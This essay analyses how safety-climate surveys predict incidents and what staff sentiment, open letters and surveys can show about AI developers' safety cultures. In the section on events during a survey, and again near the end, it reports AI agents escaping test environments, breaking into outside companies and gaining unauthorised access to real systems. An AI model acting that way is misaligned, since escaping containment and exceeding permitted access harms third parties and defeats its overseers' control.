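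Bergman and colleagues conclude that a climate score can predict the more serious incidents for only about three months. They recommend surveying staff at least every quarter, and possibly every month. By that standard, the 2003 survey on Snorre A was long out of date when the blowout happened in November 2004. The score in Bergman's study was still related to minor incidents after two years, so it is too sweeping to say, as Bergman does in Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*, that an assessment has "basically no predictive power" from four months on.

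The table doesn't show results for individual months, because each period includes the earlier ones. But the published regression coefficients can be used to estimate them roughly. Subtracting the one-month coefficient from the two-month coefficient, for example, gives an estimate for the second month alone. For minor incidents, sites with better scores tended to do better in all 24 months. For more serious incidents, the relation was clear in the first month, almost absent in the second and present again in the third, then fluctuated around zero.

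If the score were steadily going out of date, its predictive power would probably fade more smoothly. Chance may explain the unevenness, because the more serious incidents were rare. If the site averages in the paper are counts, as they appear to be, a typical site had about five such incidents in the year after the survey. The first month's result would then depend on roughly twenty incidents across all 42 sites, and a few more or fewer could have changed it a lot. The three-month limit is therefore a rough estimate from one company.

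The study also cannot show that the climate changed, because the company ran the survey only once. If employees' perceptions had changed completely after three months, the old scores should have stopped predicting minor incidents too. Something about the sites evidently lasted for two years, perhaps their climate, a deeper culture, or a physical hazard that the researchers did not allow for.

### What the correlations amount to

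Studies of other workplaces also find that a better climate goes with fewer injuries, though the relation is modest. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined 11 results from studies that measured the climate of a group or organisation and counted later injuries. The average correlation was -0.24. They report that Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found correlations of -0.33 for accidents after the survey and -0.22 for accidents before it. Clarke combined results for individuals with results for groups.

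Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure explains in the other. The square of -0.24 is about 0.06, so climate explained about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries between groups. Clarke's figure of -0.33 corresponds to about 11 per cent.

Suppose a company ranks 100 teams by climate and by injuries, and the correlation is -0.24. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, about 29 of the 50 teams with poorer climates would be in the half with more injuries, compared with about 21 of the 50 teams with better climates. The difference might be worth acting on across a large company, but the score would be a poor predictor of any one team's injuries.

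The correlation also varies a lot between settings. Beus and colleagues estimate that its true value could range from -0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate might go with more injuries. Questions about management's commitment to safety, such as the AI developer's, had a stronger average correlation of -0.30, and the range stayed below zero.

Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 American government report suggesting that as many as two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. If this fear is greatest where the safety climate is worst, the worst workplaces will look safer in the records than they are, and the measured correlation between climate and injuries will understate the real one.

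Correlations also tend to be larger for groups than for individuals. For injuries before the survey, Beus and colleagues found correlations of -0.29 for groups and -0.16 for individuals. They report that a 2009 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues also found larger correlations for groups.

Part of the reason is probably statistical. Suppose each employee has a one in fifty chance of being injured in a year. Nearly everyone will go uninjured, whatever they think of their managers, so there is little for their opinions to predict. A site with 500 employees would average about ten injuries a year, so injury counts can vary more between sites. Site averages are also more reliable than single answers. At the chemical manufacturer they had a reliability of 0.89, although an employee's site explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers.

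Beus and colleagues prefer the explanation that people who share a view of how much safety matters will behave more alike, so the group's climate has a stronger effect on its injuries. They admit that they cannot rule out the statistical explanation, and both may be true. Under either explanation, a correlation between groups does not measure how well one employee's opinion predicts that employee's accidents.

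### When accidents change the climate

Suppose a refinery has a serious fire in October and surveys its staff in January. Low scores might suggest that a poor safety climate contributed to the fire, but the fire could also have lowered the scores, which researchers call reverse causation. Employees who had trusted management might have lost that trust when they saw how badly the company had maintained its equipment.

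This problem affects much of the research. Of the 53 results that Beus and colleagues collected, 42 related climate to injuries that had already happened when climate was measured. Most of the original researchers had treated these injuries as an outcome of climate. Beus and colleagues argue that such studies instead test whether injuries influence climate, which Zohar's theory allows, since employees judge the priority of safety partly from accidents.

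They then compared the two directions for groups and organisations. Earlier injuries predicted climate with a correlation of -0.29, while climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of -0.24. They describe the difference as very small. With only 10 results for one direction and 11 for the other, it could easily be due to chance. Clarke's figures also show the opposite pattern. The comparison is good evidence that both directions deserve attention, but it does not show which is stronger.

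The chemical manufacturer's records are just as hard to interpret in this direction. More serious incidents in the month before the survey explained 5.8 per cent of the differences in climate between sites. When Bergman and colleagues counted these incidents over the previous 7 to 12 months, they explained less than 1 per cent, but over 23 months they explained 8 per cent. Employees might well remember last month's accident, or a site's bad reputation built up over two years. It is less clear why incidents over a single year should hardly matter, so at least part of this pattern may be chance.

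Zohar's 2000 study of minor injuries measured climate before the injuries happened, but even that does not prove that climate caused them. A site with dangerous machinery may have many injuries both before and after a survey. If the earlier injuries lower the climate score, the score will predict the later ones even if climate caused none of them.

Some questionnaires make this worse by asking how dangerous the work is. Beus and colleagues found a group-level correlation of -0.47 between answers about job risk and earlier injuries, though based on only three studies. Firefighters could truthfully report that their work is dangerous even if their managers always put safety first. Such questions can make a climate survey look better at detecting poor management than it is.

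### Measuring more than once

Researchers can separate cause from effect more easily if they measure both climate and safety several times. Bergman and colleagues summarise a 2006 study in which Neal and Griffin tracked accidents in work groups for five years and measured climate in the second and fourth years. Climate in the second year predicted accidents in the fifth year, but not in the third or fourth. Accidents were not directly related to later climate.

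It is hard to think of a process that would lower accidents after three years but not after one or two. The result also does not fit the idea that a climate score expires after three months. A single work group has few accidents, so chance could produce or hide a relation between climate and accidents in any one year.

In *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, Cooper and Phillips examined whether climate and behaviour changed together. They surveyed a packaging plant with 540 staff at the start of a programme to improve safe behaviour, and again 12 months later. Employees also scored their colleagues' behaviour with safety checklists.

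In both surveys, departments with higher scores on the main climate factor also behaved more safely, with correlations of about 0.9. Changes in climate and behaviour over the year were less closely correlated, at 0.56 across six departments, which was not statistically significant. In the coating department, for example, the climate improved slightly while the share of safe behaviour fell from 69 to 52 per cent.

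Cooper and Phillips conclude that a change in climate scores need not reflect an equal change in behaviour. The coating department's results support this conclusion, and a company would be unwise to treat a better survey result as proof of safer work. But the study cannot show that changes in climate scores and behaviour were unrelated. With only six departments, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study's correlation of 0.56 is compatible with either a strong relation or none.

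The measurements were not fully comparable either. The response rate fell from 69 per cent to 35 per cent, so the second survey may have reached a different mix of people. The checklists also changed, because once everyone had performed a behaviour safely for ten weeks, employees replaced it with one that still needed attention. A department could therefore become safer and still score lower on the harder checklist.

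### Accidents too rare to test

Bergman and colleagues had planned to analyse a more severe category of incidents, which covered deaths, permanent disabilities and damage above $150,000, but the 42 sites had too few of them in four years. The study therefore cannot show whether a climate survey predicts the accidents that companies most want to prevent.

A larger study would help less than one might expect, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose sites with a good climate average one catastrophe in 1,000 years of operation, and sites with a poor climate average two. Researchers would need about 24,000 site-years of records from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 100 sites in each group, that would take about 240 years. If they counted minor injuries instead, and the sites averaged five and ten a year, they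 would need only about five site-years from each group. Real sites differ in other ways, so a real study would need more.

Researchers therefore test their questionnaires on minor injuries. They usually justify this by saying that a run of minor injuries often comes before a severe one, as Beus and colleagues note. That may be true for some accidents, but gloves that prevent cuts don't stop a runaway chemical reaction. At the chemical manufacturer, climate predicted minor incidents for two years and more serious ones for perhaps three months. Since the relation can differ that much between minor and more serious incidents, we can't assume that it extends to explosions.

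An AI developer could check whether teams with better climate scores skip fewer tests or release fewer faulty updates. Finding such a link would be useful in itself and would show that the answers reflect something about the team's work, but it would not show that the survey can predict a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. That would require explaining how the catastrophe could come about and showing that the survey detects conditions that make it more likely, such as a fear of reporting faults.

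### One survey or a series

A single survey can show how employees see the company at the time and which teams see it differently. If half the testers at an AI developer answer that their manager would not delay a release, the developer has good reason to investigate at once, even if the answer might change within six months. But one survey cannot show whether the climate is improving or worsening. A score of 3.4 might be the low point after a difficult launch, or the best result in years.

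A series of surveys can show whether scores are rising or falling, and sometimes what happened before they changed. If scores fall in the quarter after a company shortens its testing period, and incident reports rise only later, the incidents cannot have caused the first fall. Comparing teams with and without the shorter testing period would give stronger evidence that the change lowered scores, because something like a company-wide pay dispute should affect both groups.

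The series is informative only if each survey measures the same thing in comparable groups. Suppose six members of a ten-person team rate their manager's commitment to safety at 4 and the other four rate it at 2, for an average of 3.2. If the four critics resign and the company does not replace them, the average in the next survey rises to 4, although nobody has changed their mind and the manager has done nothing differently. The company could detect this by recording how many people leave each team and asking them the same survey questions as they leave.

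Climate surveys can mislead even when they run for years and have many respondents. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* analysed 110,014 questionnaires that US Naval aircrew completed over ten years, and found substantial, non-random response bias. A large sample tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that push answers in the same direction. If employees at an AI developer learn that low scores bring unwelcome attention from head office, the developer's scores could rise every quarter while its testing gets worse.

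## What staff sentiment or one survey can show about an AI developer's culture

An outsider who wants to know how an AI developer's staff see its approach to safety can read resignation statements, open letters, press interviews and ratings of the company's policies. None of these is a climate survey, and none comes with a test of whether people who work together agree. A developer may also survey its own staff, but it decides whether anyone else sees the results.

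### People who leave and people who stay

Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Leike reported what management favoured when safety and products competed for the same resources, which is the right kind of evidence on Zohar's theory. But his report is one person's perception, known as psychological climate. To show that OpenAI had a poor safety climate, a researcher would have to find that other people under the same management shared his perception. Leike had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, which may have made him angry but also gave him an unusually close view of how they chose.

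Guldenmund would treat Leike's statement as evidence that still needs interpreting. He would want to compare it with artefacts, such as how OpenAI divided its computing power, and then ask what its leaders took for granted when they divided it that way. Leike's words are consistent with two explanations: the leaders could have cared more about products than about safety, or they could have assumed that selling products was the only way to pay for safety research.

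Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a broader protest. Coxon had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake.

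According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because people under pressure to race have to "cut corners". On Zohar's theory, this admission matters more than the accusation. Coxon reported no occasion when Anthropic put speed ahead of safety, so his resignation is weak evidence of a poor safety climate there, even if his fears about the future are well founded.

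Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing highly capable models, wrote that more senior staff are generally more worried, and that many people at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" (TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026)). A few hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)).

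Most of these statements are about how dangerous the technology is, not how much priority safety gets. Staff may be frightened at a company that still releases every model on schedule, or calm at one where managers always wait for the tests. Marks came closer to the question of priority when he said that developers carry on despite the risk because of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals.

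Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes Anthropic as taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Zohar would want a climate survey to ask about this priority in almost the same words. But a company's claim about itself is an espoused value, and someone still has to find a case where safety and speed were in tension and check which the company put first.

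Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. "Many" is imprecise, and people who talk to reporters may differ from those who don't. If the report is right, though, employees will soon be able to judge management by what it does with those models. The debates also suggest that neither company takes release for granted, since people don't usually debate their basic assumptions.

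### A letter that the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder describes it as a request for the ability to brake if necessary, on the grounds that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for this, but did not ask for a pause.

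A GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from that day had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly a quarter of the entries (267) were anonymous. By the next day, there were more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

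These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the companies' cultures. The companies differ in size, and a larger share of signatures might only mean that signing was easier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an endorsement from OpenAI itself. An engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with company leaders, which takes little courage and may even help a career. The anonymous signatures are also hard to interpret, because some signers may have feared their employer while others may just not have wanted their names on a public list.

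The signatories also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder noted. Seventy had left comments by the time akrolsmir made a copy. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. All three signed the same text, so a signature shows less agreement than it seems to.

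Some comments come closer to what Zohar wanted to measure than the statement does. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets "momentary attention" before everyone goes back to the race. Jon Wolverton of Google thought that competition pushed all the labs to "minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Both comments are about whether safety or speed takes priority when they conflict, but they describe the whole industry, not what the writer's own managers do. An employee could think that the industry neglects safety but that their own team is an exception.

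For Guldenmund, the statement records what its signatories espouse. A researcher looking for deeper assumptions might notice how many people at rival companies repeat that nobody can slow down alone. Since they say so openly, it is probably not a basic assumption in Schein's sense, but it may rest on one, such as that a company has to stay at the frontier to have any influence on how AI turns out. A list of names can't confirm that, so the researcher would have to find out whether managers seriously consider falling behind as an option or whether nobody thinks to suggest it.

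A letter that pressures the employer is better evidence of whether staff feel free to disagree. In another letter from 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. On Zohar's theory, other employees would learn even more from how the companies treated the signatories.

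### Ratings and the EU's survey

Independent raters have tried to judge AI developers' culture from their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the published policies in which developers explain how they will handle severe risks. It gives xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 50 per cent for having a strong risk culture and 75 per cent for a strong "speak-up culture".

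xAI received part of its credit for risk culture for planning to survey its employees. But it proposed to ask them to forecast "important future developments in AI", such as benchmark results, and an employee could predict those perfectly without knowing whether management would delay a release. Its speak-up score was for promising that staff could report violations anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. These promises are also espoused values, and employees will decide whether to believe them when they see what happens to someone who makes a report.

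The European Union includes staff surveys in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture", and *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives seven example indicators of such a culture. One is that anonymous surveys find staff "comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar enough with the company's safety framework to understand it.

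A survey built on this wording would measure three rather different things:

- **Comfort in raising concerns** is a perception of the workplace, and the closest of the three to safety climate. It shows whether people expect trouble if they speak, but not whether speaking changes anything. If managers listen politely to every concern and then release the model anyway, staff may feel entirely comfortable.
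- **Awareness of channels** is knowledge. A company can raise it in an afternoon by emailing everyone a link.
- **Understanding the framework** is also knowledge, and employees are poor judges of their own. A short quiz would measure it better than asking people whether they understand.

None of this covers the priority of safety over speed, which is central to Zohar's definition. A developer that used the wording as its questionnaire could report excellent results without asking whether anyone had ever postponed a release. The term "concerns" also needs breaking down, because the crew of the Deepwater Horizon felt free to raise some problems but not those that managers on shore would have to deal with. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer might readily report a bug but hesitate to question a launch date that the chief executive has already announced.

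The survey is also only one example of an indicator, and a company can rely on others. Several are closer to Zohar's enacted priority, including whether incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, whether staff use the reporting channels, and whether the company acts on the reports. The same document also commits signatories to giving risk managers suitable staff, money and computing power, the last of which Leike said his team had lacked. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, with an analysis of the root cause. A regulator could therefore compare a survey with other evidence, which a reader of a press release could not do.

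Developers may treat the seven indicators as a list of parts to install. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against this and describes culture as a "permitting frame" that lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one when safety demands it. By that standard, one well-documented case of a junior tester stopping a vice-president's launch and keeping their standing might be better evidence of a developer's culture than a good score for comfort.

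### 82 per cent of whom?

Suppose an AI developer asks its 1,000 employees whether they agree that "Safety comes first at this company". Of the 600 who answer, 492 (82 per cent) agree, and the company announces that it has a strong safety culture.

If the 600 respondents were a random sample of a much larger workforce, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But employees choose whether to answer. The share of the whole workforce that agrees could be anywhere from 49 per cent, if all 400 who did not reply would have disagreed, to 89 per cent, if they would all have agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but non-response can skew the result by far more than the margin of error.

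The overall average may also depend on how fast the company has hired. Suppose 240 of the respondents joined within the past year and 228 of them agree (95 per cent), while 264 of the 360 longer-serving staff agree (73 per cent). Many of the newcomers have never seen a safety concern threaten a launch, so they may be repeating what recruiters told them. The longer-serving staff have more experience to draw on.

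Departures can then improve the score. If half of the 96 longer-serving respondents who disagree leave, and their replacements answer like the other newcomers, agreement rises from 82 to about 90 per cent with no change in how the company treats safety. A survey of the remaining staff would leave out the critics who left, while resignation statements would come almost entirely from critics, so the two sources would be biased in opposite directions. Exit surveys would reduce the bias if the company published them with its other survey results.

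Recruitment also affects survey results. Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for putting safety first, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If many others did the same, a survey of personal attitudes would find much concern for safety that employees already had when they joined. These employees might also judge management more harshly than staff at a less careful company would, because they would expect more of it. Two companies that behave identically could therefore get different scores.

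The average can also hide differences between jobs. Suppose that 40 of the 600 respondents test models before release, and only 14 of them agree. Of the other 560, who work in areas such as sales, recruitment and product design, 478 agree. The total is still 492, but 35 per cent of the testers agree, compared with 85 per cent of everyone else. The testers are the people most likely to have seen safety and speed conflict, so on Zohar's theory their answers should have been the main result reported.

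Guldenmund describes three views of culture that lead to different readings of this split. On the integration view, an organisation has one substantial culture, so the split is probably a sign that something has gone wrong with it. On the differentiation view, an organisation has several subcultures, and the testers may simply have their own. On the fragmentation view, people constantly reinterpret events, so little in a culture is permanent. This view may suit a company that doubles in size, reorganises and replaces its main product within a year. Guldenmund draws on the first two.

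Many employees at these companies also own shares or expect to, which gives them a financial reason not to damage the company's reputation. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value, although he still held equity in OpenAI (Mills). Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. People who stay until their shares vest may be honest when they praise the company, but outsiders have less reason to trust their praise.

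Confidentiality makes employees' public statements vaguer. An employee who saw a manager cut short a particular test may not be able to describe it without revealing something about an unreleased model, but can still say that the industry is moving too fast. This may be one reason why AI researchers publicly say a lot about the future of humanity and little about what happened before a given launch, although details of the launch are what would help someone judge a company's climate.

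Anonymity probably makes staff more candid in surveys, but it can also hide differences between teams. For *When technology is not enough* (2025), a study of cybersecurity culture at an industrial organisation, the researchers promised participants that nobody would link their answers to them or their units in any evaluation. At an AI developer, such a promise could prevent comparisons between testers and other staff, and between one manager's team and another's. An outside organisation could hold the team names and publish results only for groups above a certain size, but some testing teams may be too small to include.

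A company that asks staff a single question about safety cannot tell whether they were thinking of office accidents, misuse of its products or the end of the world. It also can't check whether they answer similar questions in a similar way. Even a few questions per topic may not be enough, however large the workforce. The company-wide survey in *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (2026) went to 21,148 people and had to be short, so it covered several topics with only a few broad questions. Its internal consistency, which is how closely the answers on one topic go together, was between 0.23 and 0.67, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want.

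### When something happens during the survey

Even a survey with better questions may reflect an unusual week at a company. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, and at least one signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, cited the break-in as a warning sign. Some of the sentiment in the letter was probably a reaction to the news.

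If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in the last week of July, the score could have risen or fallen. Employees might have thought less of management for letting the agents escape, or more of it for stopping the training, which is the sort of costly decision that Zohar expects them to notice. A single score would combine the two reactions. Separate questions about what happened before the incident and what managers did afterwards would help to distinguish them.

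The pause is weaker evidence of climate than it might seem. Managers have little choice after a widely reported break-in, and on Zohar's theory people learn priorities from a stable pattern of decisions. Staff would learn more from whether managers delayed a model the following spring over a concern that nobody outside the company knew about. Even a good climate score may be out of date within months, so the company would benefit from repeating the survey by that spring.

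A researcher who follows Schein would value a pause more as a chance to observe people. Guldenmund reports Schein's view that trying to change a culture can bring it closer to the surface, though members may only experience this as anxiety. During a pause, people have to explain to one another why they have stopped and when they should start again. An observer could hear whether they mostly discuss what still needs fixing or return in every meeting to how far ahead a rival will be by September. These conversations suggest different assumptions, and a questionnaire would not record them.

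### People who have seen more than one company

Guldenmund also argues that members of a group notice its core assumptions only by comparing it with a contrasting culture. If this is right, people who have worked at several AI developers should be unusually useful informants. Leike and Coxon both worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and both are among Anthropic's signatories on "Pacing the Frontier".

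In his resignation statement, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first (TheWrap). He told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

His statement describes two companies that might get similar survey results for different reasons. Staff at one might agree that safety comes first because they have not thought hard about the worst outcomes. Staff at the other might agree because they think winning the race is the safest thing to do. The second belief would be especially hard to detect with the survey item "Safety comes first at this company", because people who hold it could release a model early and sincerely believe they were putting safety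 first.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. This weakens his evidence under Zohar's theory, because he had little time to see how managers resolved repeated conflicts. It may be a strength under Guldenmund's, because a newcomer still notices what longer-serving colleagues have stopped seeing. They can both be right, since Coxon may be a good source on what people at Anthropic take for granted even if he is unreliable on how often they act on it.

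People who move between companies are also a biased sample, because someone who leaves one developer for another has usually decided that the second is better in some way. A researcher should therefore interview people who have moved in each direction and ask them the same concrete questions, such as who could stop a release at each company and when someone last did. If both groups describe the same difference between the companies, a grudge is unlikely to explain it. The researcher would also have to account for when each person worked at each company, because OpenAI in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026 may differ as much as two companies do.

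AI developers' cultures may differ less than people expect. Guldenmund regards cultures as a product of trial and error and of survival. On that view, a firm that has not yet faced serious problems may not have developed a distinctive culture. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. A company that young may still rely on what its founders brought with them, or on beliefs it shares with the rest of the field.

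If so, asking whether a young developer has a strong safety culture may be premature. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models broke out of tests or gained access to real systems without permission (Mint). How they handle these problems could become the "correct" way they later teach newcomers. Zohar's safety climate needs less history, because a new team has one as soon as its members have seen enough decisions to agree on what their manager puts first. In a fast-growing company, researchers may be able to study only climate, not culture, with any confidence.

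### Rewriting the headline

The claim that a company has a strong safety culture is ambiguous. "Strong" could mean that staff agree closely in their survey answers (climate strength) or that their answers are favourable (a high climate level). A company where everybody agrees that deadlines come first has a strong culture in the first sense. The word can also mean "better than its rivals" or "good enough". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate, which is consistent.

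Guldenmund also calls the combination of safety and culture an unhappy marriage, because safety is a value and he thinks researchers should study a culture without judging it. In his view, a researcher can describe what a company takes for granted and then, as a separate step, judge some of it dangerous. The headline combines the two steps and leaves out most of the description.

The 82 per cent would support a narrower claim, which depends on the view that a reader takes:

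| View | What the 82 per cent supports | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zohar | "Most of those who answered think safety comes first here." | Separate questions about top management and direct managers; agreement within each team; records of what managers did when safety and a deadline conflicted |
| Guldenmund | "Most of those who answered endorse the priority that the company espouses." | Interviews, observation and documents; assumptions inferred from them and tested in new situations; comparison with another developer |
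| Denison | "The company did well on a one-question survey." Calling it a culture survey or a climate survey changes nothing. | A longer questionnaire that other developers also use; time spent inside the company |
| Cooper | "Staff perceptions, which are one part of the culture, look good." | A count of how often testing finished before release; an audit of who can stop a release |
| Sherratt and colleagues | "82 per cent agreed with a statement about safety." | The number of testers, their workload and the time they get for each model, compared with a proper climate survey |

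Zohar's evidence is the easiest to collect. The developer could replace its one statement with a questionnaire about specific conflicts, or ask staff to rank safety, speed and profit, much as workers at Texas City had to rank their managers' priorities. It could report testers' results separately and publish the response rate.

Guldenmund's kind of evidence takes longer to gather because the researcher has to keep revising. In the cycle Guldenmund describes, the researcher infers some assumptions, predicts a situation in which they must become visible, and checks whether they do. Suppose interviews at the invented developer suggest that people assume a powerful model is always safer in their hands than in a rival's. The researcher could predict that a rival's launch will make managers shorten their own tests, even if nobody has shown that the rival's model is dangerous. If the next launch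 has no such effect, the researcher has to revise or drop the assumption. The work ends when new material adds nothing more, the assumptions prove to be shared, and they help to answer the question that prompted the study.

Some evidence would help on either view. Suppose the developer opened its release records, and they showed that testers had objected to five launches in the past two years and managers had postponed four of them. On Zohar's theory, this would make it much more believable that the 82 per cent were describing something they had seen. A researcher who shared Guldenmund's view would also want to know why the fifth launch went ahead, and whether anyone at the company thought that needed explaining.
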